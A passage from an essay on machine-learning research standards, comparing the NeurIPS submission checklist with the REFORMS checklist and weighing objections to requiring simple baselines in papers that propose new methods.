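NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions that omit its 16-question checklist. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a voluntary list of 32 items that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on.

| Topic | NeurIPS 2026 | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of baselines | No question | Justify that the baselines are appropriate |
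| Tuning | Settings and how the authors chose them | Details of the tuning |
| Code | Scripts for the new method and the baselines | Code and, if possible, one script for all results |
| Uncertainty | Error bars and what they cover | Estimates and how the authors calculated them |
| Computing | Hardware and time per run, total including failed runs | Hardware, software and time |

NeurIPS therefore asks how authors ran their baselines but not whether they included a simple one. Authors may also answer "No" to a question if they give a good reason, such as the expense of repeated runs. The reviewing guidelines come closer to requiring a simple baseline when a paper proposes a new method for a specific real-world use. NeurIPS wants such a paper to compare its method with commonly used methods from outside machine learning as well as with baseline machine-learning methods.

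REFORMS does cover the choice of baseline, but it is meant for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on new methods, "such as a typical NeurIPS paper", though they think parts of the list could be useful there. So neither list requires a simple baseline in the papers that introduce most new architectures.

Checklists seem to lead more authors to share code and data. Kapoor and colleagues cite a count in which about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2018 came with both. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the figure rose to over 75%, even though sharing remained optional. Other pressures to share code may have contributed, and the count doesn't measure whether the comparisons in those papers improved.

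### Objections to requiring a simple baseline

The most common objection is the extra work. Kapoor and colleagues concede that another list may seem burdensome but think that repeated errors across fields justify it. A simple baseline adds little work. A linear model usually takes minutes to fit, and a language model can write the script, although the cases from Fei and colleagues show that authors need to check which inputs the script gives each method. Tuning a strong older network takes much more computing. Authors who can't run 100 trials of it can give both methods 10, which is fairer than giving their own model 100 and the rival 10, and takes less computing.

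Authors also fear that reviewers will dismiss a paper if a simple method does nearly as well. NeurIPS tries to prevent this. Under its guidelines, a paper can be original without a new method, for example by evaluating existing methods or showing better efficiency, and its checklist includes a promise that reviewers won't penalise honesty about limitations. NeurIPS also accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but the result must be surprising and the paper must include a deeper analysis. A paper that only reports a tie with linear regression would probably not qualify. Reviewers may not follow the guidelines, and authors still have an incentive to leave out an embarrassing baseline.

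Readers can also accept simple methods too readily. Within a few days, before most readers knew about the ties, the gzip code had more than 1,500 stars on GitHub, a sign of approval from other programmers. Reviewers should therefore check a surprising win for a simple method as carefully as one for a neural network.

A third objection is that accuracy isn't the only contribution a paper can make. A proof needs no experiment, and under the NeurIPS guidelines reviewers should not penalise theory papers for lacking one. Whether a paper needs a baseline, and which one, should depend on what it claims. A paper that claims higher accuracy should report the accuracy of a simple baseline, and one that claims speed should report how long a simple method takes to reach the same accuracy. A paper that claims its model discovers something new should compare it with a simple way to make the same discovery.

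Recht's criticism also suggests a risk that authors will include only a token baseline. Logistic regression with default settings would satisfy a rule to "include a simple baseline", but on the Reuters articles it would have made the network look 12 points better. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for the baseline's script and the number of settings the authors tried, which are harder to fake than a row in a table.
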